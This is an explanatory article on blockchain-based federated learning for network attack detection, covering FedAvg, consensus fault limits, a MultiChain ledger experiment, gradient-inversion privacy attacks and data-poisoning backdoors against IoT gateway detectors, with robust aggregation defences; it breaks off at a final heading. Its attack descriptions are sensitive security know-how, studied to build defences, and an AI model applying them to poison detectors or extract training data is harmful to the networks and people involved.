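# Blockchain-based federated learning for attack detection: what the architecture guarantees and what it does not

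## Background: detection models, federated learning and blockchains

Blockchain-based federated learning for attack detection lets several organisations or devices train one attack detector together without pooling their network traffic. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters. An aggregator, which may be a server or a program, combines these into a shared model. A blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together, holds evidence of who sent what and when. Researchers have proposed such systems for settings such as vehicles, industrial equipment and household devices.

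The blockchain can make that evidence very hard to alter, but it provides much less assurance that the shared model detects attacks. The literature does not always distinguish between these two properties.

### What a learned detector takes in and returns

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a computer or network for signs of attack. Older systems compare traffic with stored patterns of known attacks. A learned IDS uses a statistical model fitted to past traffic. Its input is typically a row of numbers describing one flow, which is the traffic between two addresses over a short period. These numbers, called features, include the flow's duration, the number of packets in each direction, their average size and the port. CICFlowMeter, a common extraction tool, produces about 80 features per flow. The model outputs a class, which is "benign", "attack" or the name of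 an attack type, usually with a score that the operator can compare with an alarm threshold.

Many of these models need labelled examples, and a company that has never had a particular botnet infection has no examples of it. Pooling logs across companies would fill the gap, but logs show which machines communicate and which services they run, and an attacker could use that information. Hospital traffic may also reveal information about patients. *Intrusion Detection based on Federated Learning* (Hernández-Ramos, Karopoulos et al., 2023), a review of 104 works from 2018 to 2022, gives this sensitivity as the reason organisations hesitate to share security data even when all of them would benefit.

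### Measuring a detector

Every flow in a test falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are attacks that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are attacks that it misses. True negatives (TN) are benign flows that it lets pass, and false positives (FP) are benign flows that set off an alarm. The usual measures follow:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly.
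- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that it catches. Papers also call this recall or the true positive rate.
- False alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign flows that it flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), where precision = TP / (TP + FP) is the share of alarms that are real.

In a set of 10,000 flows of which 100 are attacks, a detector that labels everything benign scores 99% accuracy but catches no attacks. A second detector that catches 90 of the attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of the benign flows, or 99 flows, has a slightly lower accuracy of 98.91%. Its F1 is about 0.62, because fewer than half of its alarms are real, while the first detector's F1 is zero. Accuracy is nonetheless the most widely used metric. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues found it in 92 of the 104 works they examined, and they warn that accuracy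 alone is unreliable on unbalanced data.

### One round of federated averaging

Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016. Its standard combining rule is federated averaging (FedAvg), and one round goes like this:

1. The aggregator picks some or all of the participants and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own data, often passing over the data several times.
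3. Each participant returns its new parameters, together with the number of examples it trained on.
4. The aggregator takes a weighted average and starts the next round with the result.

If participant $k$ trained on $n_k$ examples and ended with parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

Suppose network A trained on 8,000 flows and network B on 2,000, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If a parameter is 0.50 in A's model and −0.25 in B's, its value in the shared model is 0.8 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.35. The same calculation applies to every parameter. Each participant reports its own flow count, $n_k$, and the formula includes no check on it, so a participant that overstates its data gains influence.

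Hernández-Ramos and colleagues classified 87 of the 104 works as using FedAvg or a close variant, but they assumed FedAvg when a paper did not name its aggregation rule.

The rule has a known weakness with non-IID data, meaning data whose distribution differs between participants. Suppose the only attacks in network A's data are port scans and the only attacks in network B's are floods. A's local training includes no examples of floods, so its copy of the model can lose what it had learned about them. The same can happen with port scans at B. The average of the two copies may detect each attack worse than the copy trained on it, and since A has four times B's weight, detection of floods will probably suffer more. Further rounds may repair this or may converge slowly. Some alternatives to the rule help. FedProx, for instance, adds a penalty during local training that limits how far each copy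 can move from the shared model.

Real networks differ in this way because some devices are more exposed than others. Only a quarter of the works in the same review address the problem, and some of those just measure it. Most experiments also simulate their participants by splitting one public dataset, sometimes without regard to which machine produced which traffic.

Non-IID data also complicate security. B's update differs from A's because B trained on different data. A robust aggregation rule, which is meant to limit the effect of outlying updates, may therefore suppress B's update even though B is honest and its update is the only one trained on floods.

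Raw traffic stays local, but the updates are derived from it. A curious aggregator can therefore sometimes infer things about the local data from the updates, even while following the protocol. Nine of the 104 works add a protection such as noise or encryption.

### Hashes, signatures and consensus

A ledger in the blockchain sense is an append-only record, and it rests on three techniques.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length value. Changing a single bit of the file changes the value completely, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same value. A blockchain groups records into blocks and stores in each block the hash of the previous one. If someone edits a record in block 10, the hash of block 10 no longer matches the hash stored in block 11.

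Hashes alone would not stop someone who held the only copy of the chain from changing a block, since they could recompute every later hash. Protection comes from other computers, called nodes, which hold their own copies and follow a consensus procedure to agree on which block comes next.

Digital signatures link messages to their senders. A participant signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key was used to sign that exact message. The signature does not show whether the message is true.

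Consensus works differently on the two main types of chain. Anyone may run a node on a public chain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, so one party could pose as thousands of nodes (a Sybil attack). To keep that party from gaining thousands of votes, these chains tie influence to a scarce resource, either computing power (proof of work) or holdings of the chain's currency (proof of stake). A permissioned chain admits only identified nodes, which means somebody has to decide whom to admit. It can then use ordinary voting among a committee, which is faster, although the number of messages can become a burden in large networks.

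Many blockchains can run smart contracts, programs that the nodes execute and whose results they agree on. A contract can check that a sender is on the list of participants or that a training round is still open. It can also do the averaging itself. *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tabulates 25 systems that combine blockchains and federated learning, ten of which use smart contracts.

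The number of faulty nodes a committee can tolerate depends on how they fail. A crashed node stops, while a Byzantine node may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different nodes. Suppose $f$ of $n$ nodes are Byzantine and messages can take arbitrarily long. The $f$ nodes may stay silent, so the others must be able to proceed after hearing from $n - f$ nodes. Any two groups of that size share at least $n - 2f$ members. To prevent two groups from approving conflicting blocks, this overlap must include an honest node even if it contains all $f$ Byzantine nodes. This requires $n - 2f > f$, or $n > 3f$, so fewer than one third of the nodes may be Byzantine. If nodes can only crash, the overlap needs only one member, so $n > 2f$ is enough.

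### Which faults Hyperledger Fabric tolerates

The difference matters for Hyperledger Fabric, a widely used open-source permissioned blockchain. Fabric's peers run the smart contracts and keep the ledger, while separate nodes called orderers put transactions in sequence and pack them into blocks. Hyperledger Fabric's *The Ordering Service* lists two current options for production use, Raft and SmartBFT. Under Raft, the orderers elect a leader and copy its decisions. Raft tolerates crashes as long as a majority of orderers stays up, so three orderers can lose one and five can lose two. SmartBFT tolerates Byzantine orderers up to the bound above, which is one in four or two in seven.

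SmartBFT was released with Hyperledger Fabric 3.0 in September 2024 by LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation body that hosts the project. All earlier versions tolerated only crashes. LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Fabric v3* explains that in those versions, one orderer that departs from the protocol can make other nodes see transactions in a different order. *T-RBFT* (2026), which proposes a faster Byzantine-tolerant protocol, describes how a dishonest Raft leader could do this by altering transactions or sending different blocks to different followers. In Fabric, the signatures on a transaction should expose any alteration, so sending different blocks is the more serious danger.

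*QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator* (2026) illustrates the bound with a simulation of PBFT, the protocol from which SmartBFT descends, in which a growing number of replicas sent contradictory messages. The number of committed values fell gradually from 166 with no such replicas to 134 with six. Beyond seven, it rose sharply because the number of such replicas had passed the threshold and the algorithm no longer worked, so the higher throughput was not an improvement.

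Whether a Fabric-based design can survive one malicious orderer depends on its Fabric version and ordering service. An operator has to enable a version 3 setting to use SmartBFT, and Hyperledger Fabric keeps version 2.5, which lacks SmartBFT, as the long-term support release. Both lines are in active maintenance, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Fabric & Fabric-X Annual Report*, and a newer sub-project, Fabric-X, has its own Byzantine-tolerant ordering service. Raft is also still used in research, for example in the prototype in *ZK-Rollup for Hyperledger Fabric* (2026), which has three Raft orderers.

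### The path of one update

Suppose network B, the one that has been hit by floods, has just finished a round of training in a system that combines all of these parts. Designs vary, but a simple one works as follows.

1. *Local training.* B starts from the shared model and produces a new file of parameters. Nobody outside B checks anything here: whether the labels were right, whether the 2,000 flows exist, whether any training took place.

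2. *Signature.* B hashes the file and signs the hash along with the round number and its example count. Others can now verify that B's key signed this file. A thief with B's key would pass the same test, and so would B itself if it chose to send rubbish.

3. *Off-chain storage.* Each full node stores the entire chain, so parameter files from every participant in every round would soon fill it. B puts the file elsewhere, for example in IPFS, a peer-to-peer file system that finds files by their hash. *Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of 135 papers, cites one system, PriChainFL, that combines IPFS with signatures and smart contracts in this way. The hash lets a reader check that the file is the right one. It cannot bring back a file that the storage has lost.

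4. *Hash on the ledger.* B submits a transaction with the hash, the signature and the file's location. On Fabric, peers from the required organisations first run the contract and endorse the result. The orderers then place the transaction in a block, whatever its content. Every peer checks that the required organisations endorsed it, that their endorsements match, and that no other recent transaction has made it invalid. A transaction that fails stays in the block with a mark against it. None of this involves opening the parameter file.

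5. *Aggregation.* The aggregator downloads the file, recomputes the hash and compares it with the ledger, which exposes any change since step 2. It verifies B's signature and computes the average. In the plain version no one verifies the arithmetic, or even that B's update went into it. Some designs do better. Cai and colleagues describe a drone system in which a smart contract aggregates once enough models have arrived or a time limit has passed, and others in which a committee leader aggregates and the remaining members verify the block. Recomputing the average can reveal a wrong sum. It cannot reveal a poisoned input, since the correct average of bad updates is still correct arithmetic.

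6. *Release.* The aggregator stores the new model and records its hash. Participants download the model and compare hashes, which tells them that they all have the same one. A careful participant will also try it on traffic that it kept back from training. In this version that is the first time anyone tests how well the combined model detects attacks.

### The properties that designers claim

Surveys credit blockchain-based federated learning with much the same benefits. Five of them matter for attack detection, but they are still claims that need to be tested against particular designs.

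A blockchain-based system can avoid a single point of failure by replacing the central server with many nodes, but this depends on which parts the designer replicates. Running the ledger on twenty machines helps little if one aggregator does all the averaging or one server holds all the files.

The second property, tamper evidence, has the clearest mechanism. It holds as long as the number of faulty nodes stays within the limit the consensus protocol tolerates, and it covers a record only once the record is on the blockchain.

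Attribution comes from signatures. A signing key can be traced to an admitted organisation or device on a permissioned chain, but on a public chain it may not be traceable to any identifiable party.

Federated learning protects raw traffic with or without a blockchain. Adding a blockchain can weaken privacy if the design writes the model updates themselves to the ledger, because every node then holds a permanent copy from which a curious reader may infer something about the training data.

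The most ambitious claim is resistance to poisoning, the corruption of training data or updates so that the shared model fails. *Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* attributes some of this resistance to signatures and hashes. This seems too generous, because signatures and hashes stop an outsider from altering an honest update in transit, but a poisoned update from a genuine participant also has a valid signature and a matching hash. Smart contracts that screen out malicious participants are a more plausible source of resistance, though their effectiveness depends on how good the screening rule is.

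Cai and colleagues also list drawbacks. Consensus adds communication and computation to every round, full nodes must store the whole history, and the chain can make the system vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

Such designs seem to be a minority within federated intrusion detection, though the only available count is old. Of the 104 works from 2018 to 2022 that Hernández-Ramos and colleagues reviewed, six address the weakness of a single aggregator, and the summaries of four of those six mention a blockchain. The reviewers found that most of the proposals used the chain to store updates, left out important design details and lacked a thorough evaluation. Kale, Jadhav and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection*, cover studies up to March 2024 and report that blockchain integration has grown more popular, but they give no figure, and they put their total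 at 78 papers in one place and 70 in another. By 2026 the approach was established enough for *A Four-Paradigm Taxonomy and Systematic Survey of Blockchain-Enabled Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) to treat federated learning as one of four main ways of combining blockchains with intrusion detection. The survey also notes that results remain hard to compare across papers, and calls for standard benchmarks.

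## Recording every update on a ledger: the MultiChain experiment

The simplest way to add a blockchain to federated attack detection is to record every update on it in full and let people judge the updates later. Preuveneers, Rimmer and colleagues built such a system, one of the earliest in the field, in *Chained Anomaly Detection Models for Federated Learning* (2018). It has no cluster aggregators, voting or filter for bad updates, so it shows fairly clearly what a record contributes by itself.

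### The detector and its data

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Preuveneers and colleagues trained it only on benign traffic, so it should rebuild normal flows well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error is therefore grounds for an alarm. The method needs no labelled attacks, but the training traffic must contain no attacks.

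The traffic came from CICIDS2017, a public dataset with five days of flows from 12 machines. Monday's traffic is all benign, while the other four days include password guessing, denial of service and a botnet. The team kept 50 of the 78 features, scaled them to between 0 and 1, and used a neural network with layers of 50, 25, 10, 25 and 50 neurons. The network has 50 × 25 + 25 × 10 + 10 × 25 + 25 × 50 = 3,000 weights, which is very small for a neural network.

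The paper suggests setting the alarm threshold at the largest error the model makes on benign traffic. With training on a single machine, that error was about 0.18, although three quarters of the benign flows had errors below 0.00043. A single unusual flow would thus set the threshold at more than 400 times the error on most benign traffic, so an attack could produce errors far above normal without raising an alarm. The paper acknowledges that a high threshold may let attacks through and leaves the tuning to others.

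It also reports no detection rate. The training experiments used only Monday's data, and the accuracy of about 97% refers to benign flows. The experiment provides evidence about the overhead of keeping the record, but not about how many attacks the shared model would catch.

### What went on the ledger, and at what cost

MultiChain is an open-source platform for permissioned blockchains. Its nodes take turns creating blocks, which avoids the heavy computation of proof of work. In the experiment, a machine called host01 created the chain, published the initial model, and gave eleven other machines permission to connect, publish and create blocks.

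After each round, every participant published its weight changes as a plain list of numbers, under a label such as "host02_1". Reading an entry returns the publisher's address, the numbers, the time of the block and a transaction identifier. The aggregator also published each new shared model. With 12 participants and 50 rounds, this comes to 600 updates and 50 models, or about 1.95 million numbers, all copied to every node.

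Recording updates on the ledger is usually reported to increase the average time per round by 5–15%. That figure comes from a setup in which participants send their updates directly to the aggregator and also put a copy on the chain, so the aggregator never waits for a block. Preuveneers and colleagues also tested a stricter setup, in which the aggregator uses only updates that are already on the chain. Producing a new model then took up to 41 seconds with MultiChain's default of one block every 15 seconds, and 13 seconds with one block every 5 seconds.

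The experiment adopted the faster arrangement with a safeguard. The aggregator tracks updates that have not reached the chain. If one is still missing after four blocks, the aggregator discards it and returns to an earlier recorded model. At the default setting, participants could therefore spend about a minute using a model built partly from unrecorded updates. Anyone who cites the low overhead of this arrangement should not also claim that every model in use has a complete audit trail.

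The measurements come from up to 12 desktop computers on a fast wired network. According to the paper, the overhead depends on the number of weights, and many detectors have far more than 3,000.

### What an auditor could do with it

Suppose the operators discover that the shared model no longer flags a particular botnet, and they check the ledger to find out why.

They can see which key published each update and in which block. To identify who was responsible, they need a reliable list of who holds which key. Here that list depends on a single administrator, whom Preuveneers and colleagues assume to be honest. The key identifies the machine that did the training, which may not be the machine that caused the problem. In one configuration each participant trained on traffic from two to four monitored machines, so an infected laptop could spoil an update published under its gateway's key. The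 block's time shows when the network accepted the update, which was some time after the training.

The operators can also use the chained hashes to check that nobody has edited an update since it was recorded. This protection depends on independent parties running the nodes. If one administrator runs all twelve, the extra copies guard against data loss but do little to stop that administrator from rewriting the ledger.

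Next, they can replay the aggregation. If a weight stood at 0.50 and two participants with equal amounts of data sent changes of −0.23 and +0.10, the new value should be 0.50 − 0.065 = 0.435. If the recorded model has 0.40, the aggregator made a mistake or cheated. For unequal amounts of data, the auditor also needs the example counts that set each participant's share of the average. The ledger entry printed in the paper has no such count. This did no harm in the experiment, where every participant had the same amount of traffic, but a real deployment would have to record the counts and also which updates went into each average. MultiChain cannot run the calculation as a smart contract, so somebody has to do it outside the chain. (A later section covers cryptographic proofs that the aggregator averaged correctly.)

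Replaying the *training* is another matter, since that would take the raw traffic, which never left the participant.

Operators can easily return to an earlier model because the chain stores all of them, but it is hard to know how far back to go. The system rolls back automatically only when a confirmation is missing, not when a model gets worse at detecting attacks. Someone has to test old models against known attacks to find the last good one. Rolling back also discards the honest updates made since then. The operators cannot simply subtract the bad update and keep the rest, because every later update started from a model that already contained it.

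### A faithful record of a bad update

The chain can guarantee that its contents stay the same, but its main limit, as Preuveneers and colleagues acknowledge, is that it "cannot assure the veracity of the data". Any party with permission to write to the chain can launch a poisoning attack.

In this design, a participant could poison the model simply by letting botnet traffic into the supposedly benign training data. The autoencoder would learn to reconstruct botnet flows, their reconstruction error would fall, and they would stop triggering alarms. The participant's machine would still compute the update correctly and sign it with a valid key. An auditor who checked the signatures and hashes would find nothing wrong, because those checks don't examine the traffic used to train the model.

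The authors conclude that somebody has to monitor the content for poisoning, possibly offline, and they refer to other work for methods. They did not run a poisoning attack, but they did add one obstacle by splitting the record into two streams. Participants can write to the stream of individual updates but can read only the stream of averaged models, so an attacker who takes over one participant cannot study the others' updates and imitate them.

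The obstacle also prevents participants from recomputing the average, because they cannot read the individual updates. Each participant ran its own MultiChain node on the same machine, and the paper describes every node as having a full copy of the ledger. But it does not explain what stops an attacker who controls the machine from reading that copy.

### Does accountability deter attackers?

The record could be useful even if it does not detect poisoning, because participants who know that their updates are signed and permanent may not dare to cheat.

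This argument has some force for a company that joins a consortium under its own name, because it has a contract and a reputation to lose and cannot easily come back under another identity. Even then, the ledger deters poisoning only if someone is likely to notice the poisoning, trace its effect to a particular update, and show that it was not an honest mistake. The ledger helps mostly with the tracing. An honest company with unusual traffic may send an update that looks much like a malicious one.

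The reply is much weaker against an intruder who has taken over somebody else's machine. Preuveneers and colleagues worry about this case, and their threat model assumes that the attacker controls at least one node. The intruder signs with the victim's key, so the evidence points to the victim, and if anything the signature makes the victim's position worse because it is permanent and apparently undeniable.

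In that case, attribution still helps contain the damage. The administrator can revoke the key, and the operators can review everything else signed with it, but only after the bad update has entered the model. The prospect of blame may also push owners to protect their machines better. The experiment did not test any of this.

### What the updates reveal

An auditor can recompute an average only if the individual updates are available. If the ledger stores them in full, every node with read access can try to infer the data that produced them, just as a curious aggregator could.

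Individual updates can reveal more about the training data than their average does. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. On an image dataset, a server that passively observed individual updates was right 79.2% of the time, while a participant that saw only the combined updates was right 72.2% of the time. The attacks succeeded in large part because the same data produced repeated updates, and a ledger preserves that series of updates.

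Reconstruction is more serious, because the attacker recovers the records themselves. The basic trick needs only a division. Take a neuron $j$ in the first layer, with weights $w_j$ and bias $b_j$, which computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ from a record $x$. If $\ell$ is the training loss, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = c_j\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = c_j, \qquad \text{where } c_j = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}.$$

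Dividing the left-hand gradient by the right-hand one gives $x$ exactly, provided $c_j$ is not zero. If the weight gradients are 0.10 and 0.04 and the bias gradient is 0.20, the record was (0.5, 0.2).

In *FedDef*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried this on intrusion detectors, using four traffic datasets that included the denial-of-service part of CICIDS2017. For updates computed from a single flow early in training, they recovered the features almost perfectly and the label every time. They also tried a slower attack that searches for a record whose gradient matches the observed one. On a fully trained model, the division still worked, but the slower attack did much worse and guessed the CICIDS2017 labels correctly 52% of the time, which is about chance.

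They also trained a generator on 100 recovered benign flows, and its artificial traffic evaded Kitsune, a well-known anomaly detector, on most of the datasets. Someone who reads the updates may therefore learn how to make traffic look normal on a participant's network. Their own defence has participants train on substitute records that yield similar gradients, which lowers accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points. Another option is adding noise, which a later section discusses.

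In that work the division succeeded only for updates based on one record. With several records in a batch, most neurons respond to more than one, and the division returns a mixture of them. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way to recover individual records from such batches. The attack finds neurons that responded to just one record, recovers that record, and subtracts its contribution from the whole gradient. It then repeats these steps, because each subtraction can leave further neurons with a single record. On tabular data from phone sensors, an observer who changed nothing recovered all of a 64-record batch, 47.5% of a batch of 128 and 11.5% of a batch of 256. The attack tended to recover unusual records first.

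An aggregator that tampers with the model it sends out can reconstruct records far more effectively. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) reports perfect reconstruction of batches of up to 4,096 records in tests on image and tabular data.

None of these results transfers directly to the MultiChain system. The peeling attack needs the gradient of a single step, but MultiChain participants train in many small steps and publish only the total change. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging to future work. Their attack also assumes a classifier, while the MultiChain system trains an autoencoder. It recovers at most one record per first-layer neuron, and the autoencoder has 25 such neurons. The stated 3,000 weights also include none of the bias terms that the attack divides by.

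*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that a curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned models, even when each update comes from a single image. But that work concerns image models and search-based attacks, whereas traffic detectors are often small, fully connected networks, on which the division method works much better.

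Leakage from full training rounds of a traffic detector looks plausible but unproven. That is a reason for caution with a ledger, because a published update has to withstand any attack that appears while the chain exists. In 2022 the division worked only on updates from single records, but four years later a refinement of it could separate the records in a batch of 64.

### Erasure, and the case for storing only hashes

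Permanence is a legal problem too. Traffic records can contain personal data, such as IP addresses, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. The guidelines tell organisations to plan for erasure before they build the system, and do not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. Organisations that did not plan for it may have to delete the whole chain to comply.

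The guidelines cover blockchains in general. Whether they apply to a model update depends on whether someone could reasonably use the update to identify a person, and the reconstruction results make it risky to assume that nobody could.

The EDPB advises organisations to keep personal data off the chain and, if they must record something, to store only a proof that the data existed, such as a hash computed with a secret key. Such a hash still counts as personal data, but once the organisation deletes both the original and the key, nobody should be able to link the hash to a person, as long as the key has not leaked and the hash function remains sound. The EDPB also prefers permissioned chains, where it is clearer who is responsible, and suggests other tools for anyone who does not need a blockchain's strong integrity.

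For federated learning, this favours storing the updates off-chain and only their hashes on the ledger. A detector with 10 million weights at 4 bytes each produces 40 megabytes per update, so the 600 updates of a run like the one above would take up 24 gigabytes on every node. Their hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take up about 19 kilobytes. Preuveneers and colleagues could store full updates on the ledger because their model was so small.

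Storing only hashes on the ledger still supports attribution and exposes later changes, but replay and rollback then require someone to keep the update files available. A participant that wants to hide a bad update can claim to have lost the file unless others hold copies, and each extra copy is another place from which the data can leak. If the hash uses a secret key, only people who have the key can check it.

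Deleting an update does not remove its influence from later shared models, and it makes that round impossible to replay. Poisoning may take months to come to light, so a consortium has to keep updates long enough to give auditors a realistic chance of finding it, but no longer than it can justify to a regulator. Once the files are deleted, the hashes remain on the chain, but there is nothing left to check against them.

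## Poisoned updates from genuine participants: the attack on home-gateway detectors

Preuveneers and colleagues warned that any participant could poison a shared detector, but they did not test this. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues attacked a detector for household devices in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020). Earlier backdoor attacks on federated learning had targeted image classifiers and word prediction. The system had no blockchain, but adding one would have made little difference, because the poisoned updates came from genuine participants that followed the protocol.

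### The detector in the gateway

*DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector designed to spot infected devices such as cameras and smart plugs. Each home has a security gateway that also serves as the Wi-Fi router. The gateway trains a separate model for each type of device connected to it, and a central service combines the gateways' models by federated averaging.

The gateway first turns every packet into a symbol that stands for its direction, length, port types and a few other characteristics. A recurrent neural network then estimates how probable each symbol is, given the ones before it. A packet counts as anomalous if its probability $p_i$ is below a threshold $\delta$, which the designers set at 0.01. Normal traffic also contains the occasional surprise, so a single anomalous packet does not set off an alarm. The gateway raises one only if anomalous packets make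 up more than a share $\gamma$ of a window of $w$ packets:

$$\frac{|\{i : p_i < \delta\}|}{w} > \gamma .$$

In the original tests, DÏoT detected 95.6% of attacks, and it raised no false alarms in a real smart home. The design assumes that nobody has compromised the gateways and that new devices stay uncompromised long enough for the system to learn their normal behaviour.

### Infected devices, honest gateways

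The 2020 attack does not violate the assumption about gateways, because the attacker cannot tamper with them or the central service. The attacker knows how the detector works and controls devices in fewer than half of the homes. These infected devices mix a little malware traffic into their normal traffic. The alarm depends on the share of anomalous packets, so a small enough amount does not trigger it, and the gateway stores the malware traffic with the benign traffic it will train on. The gateway then trains correctly on this data and sends the result, and the shared model gradually learns to treat the malware traffic as normal.

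Nguyen and colleagues used benign traffic from 46 devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office. The attack traffic came from five devices infected with Mirai, malware that recruits household devices into a botnet, and covered 13 kinds of activity such as scanning and flooding. The team sorted the benign traffic into 24 device types and divided each type's traffic among simulated gateways, with about 3,000 packets for each.

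The researchers first measured how much malware traffic a device could send before the detector flagged it. Across five device types, this limit averaged 36.7% of the volume of benign traffic, or a little over a quarter of the combined total.

The main experiment had 100 gateways and traffic from one type of Netatmo device. With infected devices behind 20 of the gateways and malware traffic at 35% of the benign volume, the shared model accepted all of the malware traffic as normal and still accepted all of the benign traffic. The attack fell short of complete success only when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected.

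Requiring one home in five makes the attack demanding, though the threat model also lets attackers connect their own devices. The simulated homes were unusually alike because their data came from the same pool. That probably helped the detector learn normal behaviour and should also have made poisoned updates easier to spot.

### The two defences they tried

The first defence sorted the gateways' models into two clusters by the distances between them and discarded the smaller cluster. The team tested it with 75 clean and 25 poisoned models. When malware traffic was 30% of the benign volume, the poisoned models were distinct enough for the defence to remove them. When the attacker reduced it to 20%, they were similar enough to the clean models to get through, and after three rounds the shared model accepted all of the malware traffic.

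The other defence limited the size of each update and added random noise to the average. At the highest noise level, the attack still succeeded completely within four rounds, and the model raised more false alarms, with the share of benign traffic it accepted falling to 94.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues presented the clustering test as a general version of several published defences, including Krum (defined two parts later). They did not run Krum itself, so their conclusion that the attack bypasses existing defences is broader than their evidence.

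### Label flipping, altered updates and backdoors

Researchers use several overlapping terms for these attacks. In label flipping, a participant changes the labels on some of its training examples, for instance by marking flood attacks as benign, and then trains as usual. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which proposes a defence, notes that the resulting updates can be normal in size, so a size limit may not catch them.

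Direct manipulation of updates, also called model poisoning, means changing the parameters themselves before sending them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed what an attacker gains by it. When a participant merely trained on poisoned data, averaging cancelled most of its contribution and the shared model soon forgot the backdoor. When the participant also enlarged its update to make up for the averaging, the backdoor took hold in a single round. (A hostile cluster aggregator can alter a whole group's combined update, as a later section describes.)

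A model with a backdoor misclassifies inputs that the attacker chose and behaves normally on the rest. The attacker can plant the backdoor through the training data, the model update or both. The chosen inputs may be a whole kind of traffic, such as Mirai scans, or any traffic that carries a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker adds.

The attack on DÏoT created a backdoor by poisoning training data alone. The gateways have no labelled attacks and treat whatever they collect as benign, so the attack did not flip any labels in the strict sense. It also worked without enlarging the updates, probably because it poisoned so many gateways at once.

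### One parameter, five updates

Suppose five participants have equal amounts of data, and four honest ones send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter. Their mean is 1.0. If the fifth participant sends −6, the mean of all five drops to −0.4, and the parameter changes sign. If it sends 0.7 instead, the mean drops only to 0.94, and an honest participant with slightly different traffic might send the same value. Both −6 and 0.7 would carry a valid signature and a matching hash.

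Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one participant that knows the other values can set any weighted average to whatever value it chooses. In the example, a value of −19 would bring the mean to −3. Robust aggregation rules are designed to limit this power, and three appear repeatedly in work on attack detection.

- The median is the middle value when the updates are in order. For a model with many parameters, the aggregator takes the median of each parameter separately.
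- The trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages what remains. With five participants and a share of 20%, it drops one value at each end.
- Krum selects one participant's whole update. If there are $n$ updates and at most $f$ are bad, the aggregator gives each update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2 ,$$

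where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. The method requires $n > 2f + 2$.

Krum ignores distant updates when it scores each update, because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. One would send an extreme value to shift the centre of the group, and the other would send a value at the new centre and be selected.

| Rule | Result if the fifth value is −6 | Result if the fifth value is 0.7 |
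|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum ($f = 1$) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three robust rules do well here because the honest values are close together. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with more widely spread honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is then −0.1, which came from an honest participant but has the opposite sign to the honest mean, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

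Small shifts also add up over thousands of parameters and many rounds. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, found that 20% of participants could plant backdoors in image classifiers by making small, well-chosen changes. These changes didn't hurt accuracy, and none of the defences of the time detected them. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) reports that updates designed to defeat four robust methods substantially raised the error rates of the resulting models.

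The mathematical guarantees are real but limited. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied $m$ machines with $n$ examples each, of which a share $\alpha$ is Byzantine. They showed that for strongly convex problems, a well-behaved class that excludes ordinary neural networks, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} .$$

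The trimmed mean comes close to this limit. Adding more machines shrinks only the $1/\sqrt{nm}$ term, so the bad participants keep some influence no matter how large the federation grows.

A more serious problem for attack detection is that both this analysis and the proof for Krum assume that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. If the −6 in the example came from an honest participant whose network was the only one to have seen a flood, the median and Krum would still return 1.0.

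Later work by members of the same group shows what this can cost. *FLAME* (2021) reports tests on household-device traffic in which the attackers poisoned their data and also altered their updates. Under Krum, the model accepted all of the malware traffic. Krum passes on a single participant's update, so when it selects a poisoned one, no honest updates dilute it. The median removed the backdoor completely, but accuracy on the main task was only 87.7%. FLAME's own defence, which combines clustering with a limit on update size, removed the backdoor with main-task accuracy at 99.8%. (A later section covers filters that compare models with one another.)

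### Why the overall score hardly moves

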